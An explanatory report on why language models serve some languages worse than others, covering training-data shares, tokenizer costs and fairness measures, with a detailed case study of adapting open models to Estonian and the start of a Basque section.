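# Fairness of language models across languages and cultures: what fine-tuning on a national language changes

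## How models come to serve some languages better than others

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models and can answer in dozens of languages, but not equally well. A speaker of Estonian or Persian may get clumsier sentences than an English speaker, wrong facts about their own country, or a reply that is grammatical but rude. Universities, companies and public bodies have tried to close such gaps by training existing models further on one language. How well this works depends on what causes the gaps, and the first cause is the text that developers collect.

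### Predicting the next token

Models read and write text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary of usually one or two hundred thousand entries. A token can be a whole common word, part of a rarer word, or part of a single character in a script that the vocabulary barely covers.

During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Its penalty, called the loss, is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if the text is "The capital of Estonia is" and the next token is "Tallinn", the loss is 0.22 if the model gave "Tallinn" a probability of 0.8, and 3.0 if it gave it 0.05. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the average loss slightly, and moves on to the next batch of text.

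Languages with little training text have little effect on the average loss. If English makes up half the text and another language makes up half of one percent, then cutting the English loss by 0.01 lowers the average as much as cutting the other language's loss by 1.0. The smaller language's rarer words and endings also appear only a few times, too few for the model to learn when they occur.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, put numbers on this with 774 training runs, on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The formula they fitted has the shape

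L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss in one language, E is a floor that no amount of training removes, N is the number of parameters and D is the effective amount of data. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the runs. D counts the language's own text in full the first time through and at a falling rate when training repeats it. It also counts text in other languages, at a discount that differs from language to language.

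A model can therefore get better at one language by training on text in others. In the same experiments, English was among the five most helpful training partners for 19 of 30 languages, and training on one language helped another more, or hurt it less, when the two shared a script. But languages also have to share the model's limited capacity. Longpre and colleagues estimate that serving four times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them requires 2.74 times as much text in total and a model 1.4 times as large.

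Models judge grammar less accurately in languages with little text. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested models from six families, before any training as assistants, in 101 languages. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one inflection, such as a verb that does or does not agree with its subject. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The largest models in each family averaged 97.9% in the seven languages with the most web text, 93.9% and 83.2% in the two middle groups, and 65.3% in the 36 languages with ten million tokens or fewer. That last group includes Gothic, an extinct language, so its average is a rough guide to how well models serve living communities.

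The amount of text available in a language does not alone determine how well a model handles it. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, asked GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 simple questions in 12 languages about short scenarios, such as who deceived whom. None of the three models did best in English. GPT-4o scored 94% in Spanish and 92% in Catalan, but 82% in English and 59% in Japanese, while native speakers scored between 94% and 98% in every language. Catalan has far less text than English, but closely related languages have a great deal. These are older models and the task is narrow, but the result is a good reason not to assume that models always perform best in English.

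### What the training text consists of

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) report in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that English was the main language of 40.58% of pages in its July 2026 crawl, compared with 1.35% for Turkish, 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic. W3Techs counted websites instead of pages, and its *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) lists English as the language of 49.5% of them on 15 August 2026. Neither figure is a share of tokens, because websites differ in how many pages they have and pages differ in length.

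These shares do not follow the number of speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two using a slightly earlier crawl. English had 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of the world's speakers, and German had 5.7% of pages and 1.6% of speakers. Chinese and Arabic had smaller shares of pages than of speakers, at 5.6% against 14.3% for Chinese and 0.7% against 4.1% for Arabic. Most languages' shares cannot be counted, because the software Common Crawl uses to label pages can identify only 160 of the several thousand languages in use.

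Developers then filter and reweight the text they collect, so a language's share of the training data depends on their choices as well as on how much of it is on the web. Longpre and colleagues note that only 8% of the training tokens for Llama 3, a widely used model that Meta released in 2024, were not English. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Swiss model built from the same web but trained on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of its training text in languages other than English.

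### Splitting text into tokens

Before training begins, developers also have to build the vocabulary. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, so frequent sequences become single tokens. If the sample is mostly English, English words get most of the entries, and the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, splits text in other languages into smaller pieces.

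"This is our responsibility" in Ukrainian is "Це наша відповідальність" (*Tse nasha vidpovidalnist*). *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) recorded how six tokenizers split the long last word. Google's Gemma 2 splits it into four pieces, vid-povi-dal-nist, which roughly follow the way the word is built. Alibaba's Qwen3 splits it into nine, v-i-d-pov-i-d-aln-i-st. If each English word is one token, as common words usually are, and the two short Ukrainian words are also one token each, the English sentence is four tokens long, while the Ukrainian one is six with Gemma 2 and eleven with Qwen3. A bigger vocabulary doesn't guarantee fewer tokens. Qwen3's has about 151,000 entries, but Llama 3.3, with 128,000, splits the same word into only four pieces.

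Ovcharov found an average of 1.23 tokens per word in English, 1.52 in French, 2.66 in Ukrainian and 2.78 in Estonian across six tokenizers and a set of translated texts. Comparing tokens per word is slightly unfair because Estonian often uses a word ending where English uses a separate preposition, and so needs fewer words. A safer measure is the number of tokens in a whole passage divided by the number in the same passage in English. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports a ratio for Hindi of 4.78 with GPT-4's tokenizer, which is now old, and 1.79 with Mistral-Nemo's.

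Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so at equal prices that ratio means the Hindi user of the older tokenizer pays 4.78 times as much for the same content. Answers also take longer, because models produce text token by token, and the context window, the most text that a model can take in at once, holds only about a fifth as much. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, estimated that a busy customer-service assistant running on GPT-5's tokenizer would cost about $183,000 a year in English, $339,000 in Yoruba and $1.35 million in Amharic. These figures are approximate because they assume that a message has the same number of words in every language. The Amharic figure is probably too high, since one Amharic word can express what takes several words in English, but both languages clearly cost more than English. A different tokenizer can narrow the gap considerably.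 On Somide's measure, Amharic needs 7.36 times as many tokens as English with GPT-5's tokenizer and 2.47 times as many with Gemma 4's. *M-GATE* (2026) found a similar spread for Khmer, where the same text can cost about six times as much with one provider's tokenizer as with another's.

Scarce data is one cause of this inequality and script is another. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), an early study, found that Telugu and Georgian needed up to five times as many tokens as Latin-script languages to convey the same information. In the same study, training new tokenizers on parallel text, which has the same content in every language, did not eliminate the differences between scripts. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that, among languages with few speakers, those in Latin script need few extra tokens while those in other scripts need many.

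The evidence is mixed on whether heavy splitting also makes a model's answers worse. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions, citing earlier large comparisons of tokenizers, that token counts alone are an unreliable guide to how well a model does a task. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models and found no clear effect on average, because splitting hurt some models a good deal on reasoning tests and others barely at all. The extra cost is better established, and further training does not reduce it unless developers change the vocabulary itself. A model that has learned much better Estonian still needs as many tokens as before to write the same text.

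### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained to predict the next token in a large collection of text, and it continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. An instruction-tuned model, the kind people use in chatbots, is a base model trained further to answer requests in conversation.

That further training usually has two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers to example requests. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. The adaptation projects in Estonian, Basque, Québec French and Persian that use preference pairs train on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate model to score answers.

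Language adaptation means further training to improve a model in one language, through continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or preference optimization. Continued pretraining, which comes before the other two, resumes next-token training on new text, mostly in that language. It is the main way to add vocabulary, grammar and facts, but adjustments that suit the new text can undo what the model learned from the old. Replay reduces this risk by mixing some of the earlier kinds of text, such as English prose or computer code, into the new training.

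Teams adapt existing models instead of training national models from scratch mostly because there is not enough text. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches for models of 2 billion parameters. Starting from an existing multilingual model gave the lower loss until training reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, after which training from scratch did better. Matina, one of the largest Persian collections that Mortazavi and colleagues list, has 72.9 billion tokens. A Persian team would have to train on all of it twice to reach even the lower figure, even though Persian is among the twenty or so most common languages on the web.

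The later stages of training need requests, answers and judgements that somebody has written or at least checked in the language, and these are much scarcer than raw text. Mortazavi and colleagues call Persian "annotation-scarce" because it has billions of tokens of plain text but little preference data and little labelled material for specialist fields or for varieties outside standard Iranian Persian. Even Apertus, a project that set out to avoid narrowing its range of languages, drew on 1,811 languages in pretraining but only 149 in the training that made it an assistant.

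After this later training, the largest model in every family that Chen and Jumelet tested had a lower average grammar score than before. Some of the drop may come from the test, which scores assistants on sentences wrapped in a chat format. Still, the result suggests that an assistant's command of a language can be weaker than its base model's.

### Language, knowledge and conduct

If someone in Tallinn asks a model to help her write to the city government about a building permit, the reply could be unhelpful in quite different ways.

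A model's answer could be in bad Estonian. The language has fourteen cases, and a wrong case ending can make a sentence odd or change its meaning. Grammar tests detect this kind of language error.

The answer could be in good Estonian and still name the wrong office or an invented deadline. The facts she needs are region-embedded knowledge, meaning they appear mainly in Estonian or specialized regional sources, and they may be missing from the training data of a model trained mostly on English. If anything, fluency makes this failure worse, because a well-written wrong answer is easier to believe.

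The model could also get the grammar and the office right but write a letter that is far too effusive or too blunt for an Estonian official, which is a failure of conduct. Culturally specific communication is language use whose right form depends on a community's norms, and a letter to an office is a mild case of it. Persian speakers, for example, often refuse an offer before accepting it, so a model that takes the first refusal literally misunderstands the speaker even if it knows what every word means.

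Language, knowledge and conduct overlap. Choosing between a formal and a familiar "you", for example, involves both grammar and manners. But the three are worth separating because they call for different remedies. More text of almost any kind helps with language, while knowledge requires text about the place. Conduct is mostly found in conversation between people, and Mortazavi and colleagues note that private dialogue remains sparse in Persian collections, which news, blogs and web pages can dominate. A team could therefore add billions of tokens of newspaper Persian and teach the model little about conduct, such as how to decline a second cup of tea.

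Tests likewise measure different abilities. Chen and Jumelet's sentence pairs test only agreement between words, so a high score on them doesn't show whether a model knows how property tax works in Tartu. Nor does a high score on a school exam show how the model would phrase a condolence. It also matters whether people wrote the test in the language or translated it from English, because translated questions tend to be about life elsewhere.

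### What fairness means across languages

Much of the research on fairness in machine learning examines whether errors in decisions about people, such as loans or bail, fall evenly on different groups. For language models serving different countries, the more useful idea is comparable usefulness, meaning that speakers of different languages with similar needs should get about the same amount of help from a model. Their answers need not be identical, since the right advice on a building permit is different in Tallinn and in Tehran.

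There are several ways to measure this, and they can give conflicting results. Here are three invented models, with the percentage of requests each handles acceptably in English and two other languages.

| | English | Language A | Language B | Mean of all three | Average gap to English | Worst-served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 58 | 56 | 58 | 3 | 56 |
| Model 2 | 95 | 90 | 66 | 84 | 17 | 66 |
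| Model 3 | 95 | 72 | 71 | 79 | 23.5 | 71 |

Model 1 is by far the fairest by average gap, but it is the worst choice for every user. A developer can narrow the gap just as much by making English worse as by making Language B better. Uppadhyay and colleagues raise the same objection to the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from economics that some researchers apply to language scores, because it counts a uniformly weak model as perfectly equal.

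Model 3 does best when models are judged by the score of their worst-served group, with 71 against 66 and 56. This measure cannot reward levelling down, but it can leave out losses to almost everyone else. Speakers of Language A lose 18 points in moving from Model 2 to Model 3, which has no effect on the result.

A model meets a minimum standard if every group gets at least a fixed level of service. Models 2 and 3 both pass at a level of 65, but only Model 3 passes at 70. This standard comes closest to what a school or a clinic needs to know before relying on a model, but somebody has to choose and defend the level, and the standard gives no reason to improve a model once it passes.

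For a project that adapts one model to one language, the minimum standard and the plain score in that language are usually more useful than the gap to English. That gap may narrow because the English score fell, so this is the first thing to check. Averages over many languages also need checking for how they weight each language. Chen and Jumelet count each language equally, so Gothic weighs as much as Spanish. That makes sense for studying grammar but would be a poor measure of how well a model serves the public.

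Actual differences between languages are large on any of these measures. Across 15 tests, Uppadhyay and colleagues found that scores averaged 42% in the languages with the fewest resources and 70% in those with the most. After adjusting for the model and the test, a language's score was typically 8 or 9 percentage points above or below the average.

### How to read a gain

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. A model that goes from 40% to 50% has gained 10 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms, because 10 is a quarter of 40. Both figures are correct, but "improved by 25%" sounds more impressive. Near the top of the scale, a relative gain can make an improvement sound small. Going from 90% to 95% is a relative gain of less than 6%, even though the model makes half as many mistakes. The two scores are more informative than either way of summarizing the change.

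On multiple-choice tests part of the score is luck. With four options, blind guessing gets 25%. The usual correction rescales the score so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose a model's score on a four-option test rises from 40% to 55%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20 and (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40. The raw score rose by a little over a third, while performance above chance doubled. The correction also makes it easier to compare tests with different numbers of options. For example, 60% on a two-option test corrects to 0.20, the same as 40% on a four-option test. The correction assumes that a model picks at random when it lacks the answer, so a model that can rule out an implausible option will score a bit higher than it should.

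Small tests give noisy scores. Ovcharov puts the uncertainty of a single score on a 204-question test at 5 to 7 percentage points either way, so a 3-point gain on that test may be due to chance.

Correcting for guessing can change a conclusion, as it does with Chen and Jumelet's grammar scores, where chance is 50%. Assistant training lowered the average score from 97.85% to 94.51% in the languages with the most web text, and from 65.31% to 62.53% in those with the least. The first group lost more points (3.3 versus 2.8), but the second lost a larger share of its performance above chance. After the correction, the first group's score falls from 0.957 to 0.890, a 7% loss, and the second group's falls from 0.306 to 0.251, an 18% loss.

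## Estonian: a small model that came to rank with much larger ones

About 1.1 million people speak Estonian as their first language. *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning and Evaluation in Low-Resource Settings* (Kuulmets, 2026) puts the largest collection of Estonian text at around 3.8 billion words before cleaning. By the estimates of Longpre and colleagues, that is far too little for training from scratch to beat adapting an existing model. *Eesti keel suurtes keelemudelites* ("Estonian in large language models"; Sirts, 2025) rules out training an "Estonian GPT" from scratch for the same reason. Kairit Sirts works at the University of Tartu on EstLLM, a publicly funded project to improve the Estonian of open models, which anyone can download and retrain.

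*Improving Estonian Language Capabilities in Open LLMs* (Sirts, 2025) describes commercial models, including the one that OpenAI is piloting in Estonian schools, as good in Estonian but closed. An office that handles confidential files can run an open model on its own computers instead of sending the files to a company. By developing open models, Estonia also keeps the skill of training them.

In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted two open base models with 8 billion parameters each, small enough to run on a good laptop. One was Meta's Llama 3.1, from a family trained overwhelmingly on English. The other was Apertus, a Swiss model with about 40% of its training text in languages other than English. This let them compare a model that started out strong in English but weak in Estonian to one that was already decent in Estonian.

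### Adding Estonian without losing the rest

The main mixture for continued pretraining had 35.7 billion tokens, of which 8.6 billion, or 24%, were Estonian. The rest was 9.5 billion tokens of mathematics, 7.4 billion of English text with questions and answers worked into it, 6.9 billion of English passages in textbook style, and 3.3 billion of Python code.

A quarter of the training mixture is Estonian. Most of the rest is replay, text like that used in the model's earlier training. If all the new text were Estonian, an adjustment that damaged the model's arithmetic would not increase the training loss.

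Meta has not released Llama's training data, so the team could not replay the original text and instead chose openly licensed substitutes based on Meta's published description. Before the main run, they warmed up the model on about 12 billion tokens, including carefully selected Estonian text and pairs of Estonian and English sentences, to make the change in training data less abrupt. They kept Llama's tokenizer.

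The choice of Estonian text also mattered. In early experiments, the team trained Llama only on Estonian text and compared three collections. Training on the Estonian National Corpus, which has 8.6 billion tokens and includes literature and academic writing as well as web pages, raised the average score on seven Estonian tests from 54.1% to 62.2%. FineWeb-2, a filtered web collection with 15.9 billion tokens, raised it to 61.3%, and the team's own web mixture of 19.1 billion tokens raised it to 59.6%. The National Corpus's lead over FineWeb-2 was small, but it had only about half as much text. The researchers also found many badly machine-translated websites in FineWeb-2.

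Training on the Estonian text more than once improved Llama's scores only slightly. With the full mixture, it averaged 69.5% on eight Estonian tests after one pass, 70.2% after two and 70.5% after three. Dorkin and colleagues judged that this gain did not justify the extra computation and kept the one-pass model. That model's continued pretraining took 10,592 hours of processor time on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, about 40 times as much as the later stages that turned it into an assistant.

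### What the base models gained

Four of the eight tests come from *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025), whose questions were built from Estonian sources without machine translation. They cover grammar, declension, national school exams and trivia from an Estonian board game. GlobalPIQA's Estonian questions were also written from scratch, and the other three tests are human translations. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after continued pretraining.

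| Estonian test | Llama 3.1 | Llama, Estonian text only | Llama, full mixture | Apertus | Apertus, full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar: choose the corrected sentence | 65.8 | 72.1 | 87.5 | 78.9 | 83.4 |
| Declension: choose the right case form | 58.7 | 48.2 | 61.9 | 47.8 | 52.3 |
| Trivia about Estonia | 30.0 | 45.6 | 44.9 | 32.9 | 38.9 |
| National school exams | 44.7 | 54.6 | 57.0 | 60.7 | 63.6 |
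| Belebele: reading comprehension | 67.0 | 67.0 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 78.8 |
| XCOPA: cause and effect | 53.2 | 75.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| WinoGrande: what a pronoun refers to | 59.6 | 72.8 | 74.0 | 71.1 | 75.2 |
| GlobalPIQA: everyday physical sense | 53.0 | – | 78.0 | 73.0 | 79.0 |
| Mean of all eight | 54.0 | – | 69.5 | 63.6 | 68.0 |

Llama gained 15.5 percentage points and Apertus 4.4, so Llama, which had started nearly 10 points behind, finished slightly ahead. Dorkin and colleagues conclude that a model's score in a language before adaptation may be a poor predictor of its score afterwards.

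The published relative gains are 30.4% for Llama and 7.8% for Apertus. Each is the mean of the model's relative gains on the individual tasks. Calculating from the average scores in the table instead gives 28.7% for Llama (54.0 to 69.5) and 6.9% for Apertus (63.6 to 68.0). Llama's relative gains on the eight tasks were 49.7% on trivia, 47.2% on GlobalPIQA, 41.4% on XCOPA, 33.0% on grammar, 27.5% on exams, 24.2% on WinoGrande, 15.2% on reading and 5.5% on declension. Averaging relative gains gives extra weight to tests on which the model started low. Both calculations are legitimate, but a reader who compares the 30.4% with another project's relative gain needs to know which one each project used.

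The column for Estonian text alone suggests what the rest of the mixture contributed. Training on Estonian alone did about as well as the full mixture on trivia, XCOPA and WinoGrande. It brought no gain on reading comprehension, and the declension score fell 10.5 points below its starting level. Llama probably got worse at the exercise, which requires it to work out from a few examples that it should pick one of several listed forms. It is unlikely to have got worse at Estonian case endings after training on 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian. Training on the full mixture avoided that loss and gave an average of 68.2% on the seven tests, against 62.2% for Estonian alone.

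The full run also included the warm-up, with its extra Estonian and its translated sentences, so this result does not isolate the effect of replay. The team did not have the resources to retrain the model with one ingredient removed at a time, so nobody knows whether the mathematics, the code or the English had the largest effect.

The models' English held up reasonably well. Llama's average on three English tests fell from 76.9% to 75.4%, with the largest drop, 2.2 points, on a broad test of academic knowledge. Apertus's average rose from 72.9% to 74.4%. Llama also became much better at translating into Estonian. Its score on BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, rose from 13.5 to 28.1 out of 100.

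### Abilities that Llama already had in English

In XCOPA, the model reads a short statement and chooses the more plausible cause or effect from two options. For example, it might have to choose whether a street is wet because it rained or because the shops closed early. Guessing gets half of these right, so Llama's original score of 53.2% was close to chance. Its score rose to 75.2%, an increase of 41%. Corrected for guessing, it rose from (0.532 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.064 to (0.752 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.504, which is nearly eight times as high.

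WinoGrande exists in both English and Estonian, so it helps determine whether Llama learned about causes and effects from the Estonian text or could already reason about them, but not in Estonian. Each item contains an ambiguous reference, and the model has to use common sense to decide which of two things it refers to. The Estonian version is a human translation, adapted where the original would have puzzled an Estonian reader.

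| WinoGrande | English before | Estonian before | English after | Estonian after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 78.5 | 59.6 | 76.6 | 74.0 |
| Apertus | 76.1 | 71.1 | 76.3 | 75.2 |

Llama could already solve most of these problems in English. Training narrowed the gap between its English and Estonian scores from 18.9 points to 2.6. Better Estonian accounted for 14.4 points of that reduction, and slightly worse English for the other 1.9. Apertus started with a gap of only 5 points, so it had much less to gain. In both models, the Estonian score rose to just below the English one.

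The English scores barely moved, which suggests that the new text did not teach common sense itself. Llama also did about as well on XCOPA and WinoGrande after training on Estonian alone, so the mathematics and code did not cause the gains on those two tests. Most likely, the training let Llama use in Estonian what it had learned mostly from English. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody examined how the model arrives at its answers.

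Trivia is different because a model cannot deduce the answer to an obscure question about Estonia. Llama's 15-point gain there probably reflects region-embedded knowledge, facts it learned from the National Corpus. The adapted model still gets more than half of the questions wrong.

### Teaching the model to answer requests

After continued pretraining, TartuNLP, the university's language technology group, used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on about 766,000 example requests and answers. Roughly 80% were in English, according to the model's page, *Llama 3.1 EstLLM 8B 1125 Instruct*. The most distinctive Estonian data were 46,000 questions that the public had sent to a language advice service, with replies from professional linguists. For most of the other Estonian data, the team used translation and answers written by Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model from Google.

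Preference optimization used DPO on answer pairs that were all in English. TartuNLP explains that a Finnish-language project had found no observable benefit from translating such pairs. That may be true of general helpfulness, but the model saw no judgements of Estonian answers at this stage, so it had little chance to learn how Estonians prefer to be addressed.

The team tested the adapted Llama on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. The model followed 51.7% of the instructions in the Estonian version, compared with 38.0% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own assistant built from the same base model. In English, it followed 75.3%, compared with 81.1% for Meta's assistant.

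The same fine-tuning worked less well on Apertus. The adapted version scored 46.7% in Estonian and 66.4% in English, while the Apertus developers' own assistant scored 54.8% and 78.1%. Dorkin and colleagues suspect that differences in the original training data explain this, and they warn that a recipe that suits one base model may not suit another.

### Adding a chat vector

The team used chat vector merging to combine Meta's assistant, which was better at following instructions, with the Estonian model, which was better at Estonian. This method requires only arithmetic on the finished models, with no further training.

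Call the list of the original Llama's parameters θ_Base and the list for Meta's assistant θ_Instruct. Subtracting one from the other, number by number, gives the chat vector, a record of everything that Meta's assistant training changed:

Δθ = θ_Instruct − θ_Base

The team then added this vector to the Estonian model:

θ_Merged = θ_Estonian + α · Δθ

Here α sets how strongly the chat vector is added. The best results came from setting α = 0.5 and using the Estonian model that had already been through fine-tuning and preference optimization as θ_Estonian. Suppose one parameter is 0.20 in the original Llama, 0.26 in Meta's assistant and 0.15 in the Estonian model. The chat vector's value for that parameter is 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06, so the merged model gets 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.18.

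This works only if each position in the list has the same function in all three models, which is plausible because they were built from the same base model. The team left out the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers.

Merging raised Estonian instruction-following from 51.7% to 61.4%, even though the vector came from an assistant that scores only 38.0% in Estonian. Subtracting the base model from Meta's assistant removes what the two share, including most of the assistant's weakness in Estonian, and leaves mainly the effect of training on requests and answers. If keeping to a word limit is largely the same skill in every language, a model with good Estonian can use it straight away.

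Other scores fit this explanation. After merging, the trivia score rose only from 42.5% to 42.9% and the word-meaning score from 95.7% to 96.2%, so the vector apparently added few new Estonian facts or words. Grammar rose much more, from 69.2% to 83.1%, and exams from 50.9% to 63.3%. Before any assistant training, the adapted base model had scored 87.5% on the grammar questions, so the model had probably already learned the answers and then become worse at giving them when asked. This comparison is rough because assistants and base models are tested differently.

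Dorkin and colleagues similarly suggest that the vector carries general patterns of reasoning and instruction-following, but they say the mechanism remains unclear. Merging also restored most of what the model had lost in English. The merged model followed 81.7% of English instructions and scored 77.3% on school mathematics problems, level with Meta's assistant.

### What Estonian speakers preferred

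Automatic tests of this kind cannot measure whether an answer sounds natural, so Dorkin and colleagues recruited computer science students from a course taught in Estonian, 95% of whom said Estonian was their first language. The 74 students who completed the task each compared 24 pairs of conversations without knowing which model had produced which. The median student spent 2 hours and 24 minutes on it, or about six minutes per pair.

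The conversations came from a set of 80, each with two requests, the second building on the first. They covered planning, writing in a set format, mathematics and logic. The researchers arranged the pairs into six comparisons, each designed to isolate the effect of one decision on the students' preferences. The students judged how natural and grammatical the Estonian was, whether the model dealt properly with the second request, whether the answer was useful or correct, and which conversation was better overall.

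The students preferred the adapted Apertus to the developers' own Apertus assistant in every category, by margins too large to be due to chance. Yet the adapted version had scored 8 points lower on the Estonian instruction test. People reading whole conversations evidently valued something that a program checking word counts did not detect. Another comparison tested a different kind of merging, a blend of the adapted Llama base model with the original one, and the students saw no advantage in it.

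Most of the requests were translated from an English-language collection, so the study is better evidence of how naturally the models write Estonian than of how well they know life in Estonia. The judges, who were computer science students, were also a narrow group.

The project's public website, the AI Barometer, draws on a wider range of people. Visitors type any request, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, and the site then reveals the models' names (Narits, *Help choose the best Estonian-speaking AI*). Such sites are known as arenas. This one collected about 15,000 votes on more than 50 models in its first nine months, well short of the 50,000 votes its makers had hoped for.

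The arena turns votes into scores with a method based on Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two models have scores R_A and R_B, the formula predicts that A wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 685 billion parameters, led the open models with a score of 1457. The merged Estonian model scored 1384. The formula gives DeepSeek-V3 about a 60% chance of winning a vote between them, a small advantage for a model more than 80 times as large.

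The two models share first place in the official ranking with three others. A model's rank is one more than the number of models whose entire 95% score interval lies above its own. The merged model's interval runs from 1337 to 1437 and DeepSeek-V3's starts at 1429, so they overlap by 8 points.

The merged model had only 110 votes, so its interval was wide. The version before merging had 541 votes and a score of 1376, just 8 points lower, but its interval ended at 1415 and it ranked second. With an equally narrow interval, the merged model would have ranked second too. Its shared first rank therefore means only that the votes had not yet shown any model to be better, and its true score could be well below those of the other four models that ranked first.

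Still, both Estonian versions did far better than their size would suggest. Meta's own 8-billion-parameter assistant did not rank among the top 20 open models, the lowest of which scored 1222. The merged model would be expected to win about 72% of votes against a model with that score.

The picture changes when the same models take tests. TartuNLP lists results in Estonian for several of the larger ones.

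| Model | Parameters | Arena score | Instructions | Exams | Declension | Trivia | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1442 | 78.9 | 84.1 | 64.6 | 42.3 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 1413 | 76.6 | 77.5 | 59.3 | 32.5 | 58.1 |
| EstLLM, merged | 8 billion | 1384 | 61.4 | 63.3 | 57.8 | 42.9 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 1358 | 71.6 | 83.1 | 90.9 | 47.1 | 70.0 |

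The small model matches or beats much larger ones on trivia about Estonia, as one would hope after training on 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian, but it is 14 to 21 points behind on exams. The largest Llama beats the small model on every test in the table but has a lower arena score, probably because visitors to the arena care a lot about how natural the Estonian is and often ask things that a small model can handle.

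The tests also have faults. An earlier DeepSeek-V3 release, which leads the arena, scored zero on declension and word meanings. Random guessing would have done better, so its answers must have been in a format the scoring program did not accept. TartuNLP gave every model the same prompt and cautions that the scores may not reflect a model's best performance. All the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models have improved a great deal since.

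### Truthfulness and safety

The clearest drawback is in the last column of the table, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids popular but false answers. Meta's 8-billion-parameter assistant scored 43.7% in Estonian and 52.4% in English, while the merged model scored 37.9% and 36.4%.

The 16-point loss is by far the largest change on any of the English tests. It is also the one that merging failed to repair, since the English score before merging was 36.6%. Dorkin and colleagues attribute the English losses to the Estonian fine-tuning in general and don't trace this one to a particular stage. The Estonian TruthfulQA is the only machine-translated test in the set, and Kuulmets has found that translated tests can make models look better than native ones do, so the model's exact level in Estonian is uncertain. This problem with translation does not affect the English result.

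Arena votes are unlikely to expose this problem, because a visitor who believes a common misconception has no reason to vote against a well-written answer that repeats it.

Dorkin and colleagues did no safety testing in Estonian. The fine-tuning data included some English examples of safe behaviour, but it is unknown whether the model refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Estonian as in English, or whether the merge affected its refusals in either language.

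Some risks are also specific to the country. The Institute of the Estonian Language, a partner in the project, now publishes its own leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, which covers safety as well as idioms, terminology and trivia. One of its six tests measures resistance to Russian propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the institute asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages, using neutral, biased and manipulative wording. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and those of the French company Mistral ranked in the bottom third.

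The headline of Best Marketing's *EKI* (2026), that open models repeat the Kremlin's talking points, is too sweeping, because Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 came just behind the Claude models. Results varied enormously between models, so a school or ministry that wants to use an adapted open model would have to test that model in Estonian before relying on it.

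## Basque: teaching a model to follow instructions where few instructions exist

Basque has speakers on both sides of the border between Spain and France and no known related languages. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, place it about 50th in Common Crawl, with roughly a thousandth as much text as English. Basque still has enough text for continued pretraining. Their language technology centre at the University of the Basque Country, HiTZ, has a collection of 4.3 million documents from newspapers, Wikipedia and the web, about 3.5 billion tokens.

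Basque lacked material for the next stage, in which a base model learns to answer requests. The Estonian project could draw on real questions that linguists had answered. Sainz and colleagues knew of no large set of requests and answers in Basque, either written by people or generated to a good standard. HiTZ's first Latxa models, released in 2024, were only base models, and its *Presenting Latxa* recommends them to developers, not to the general public.

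### Translating instructions from English

The obvious way to get Basque instructions is to translate English ones. Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024), in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, the base model the Estonian team also used. They first trained it on 1.5 billion tokens of Basque, repeated four times, with some English mixed in as replay. This raised its average on 12 Basque tests from 48.8% to 61.2% and lowered its English average by 2 points.

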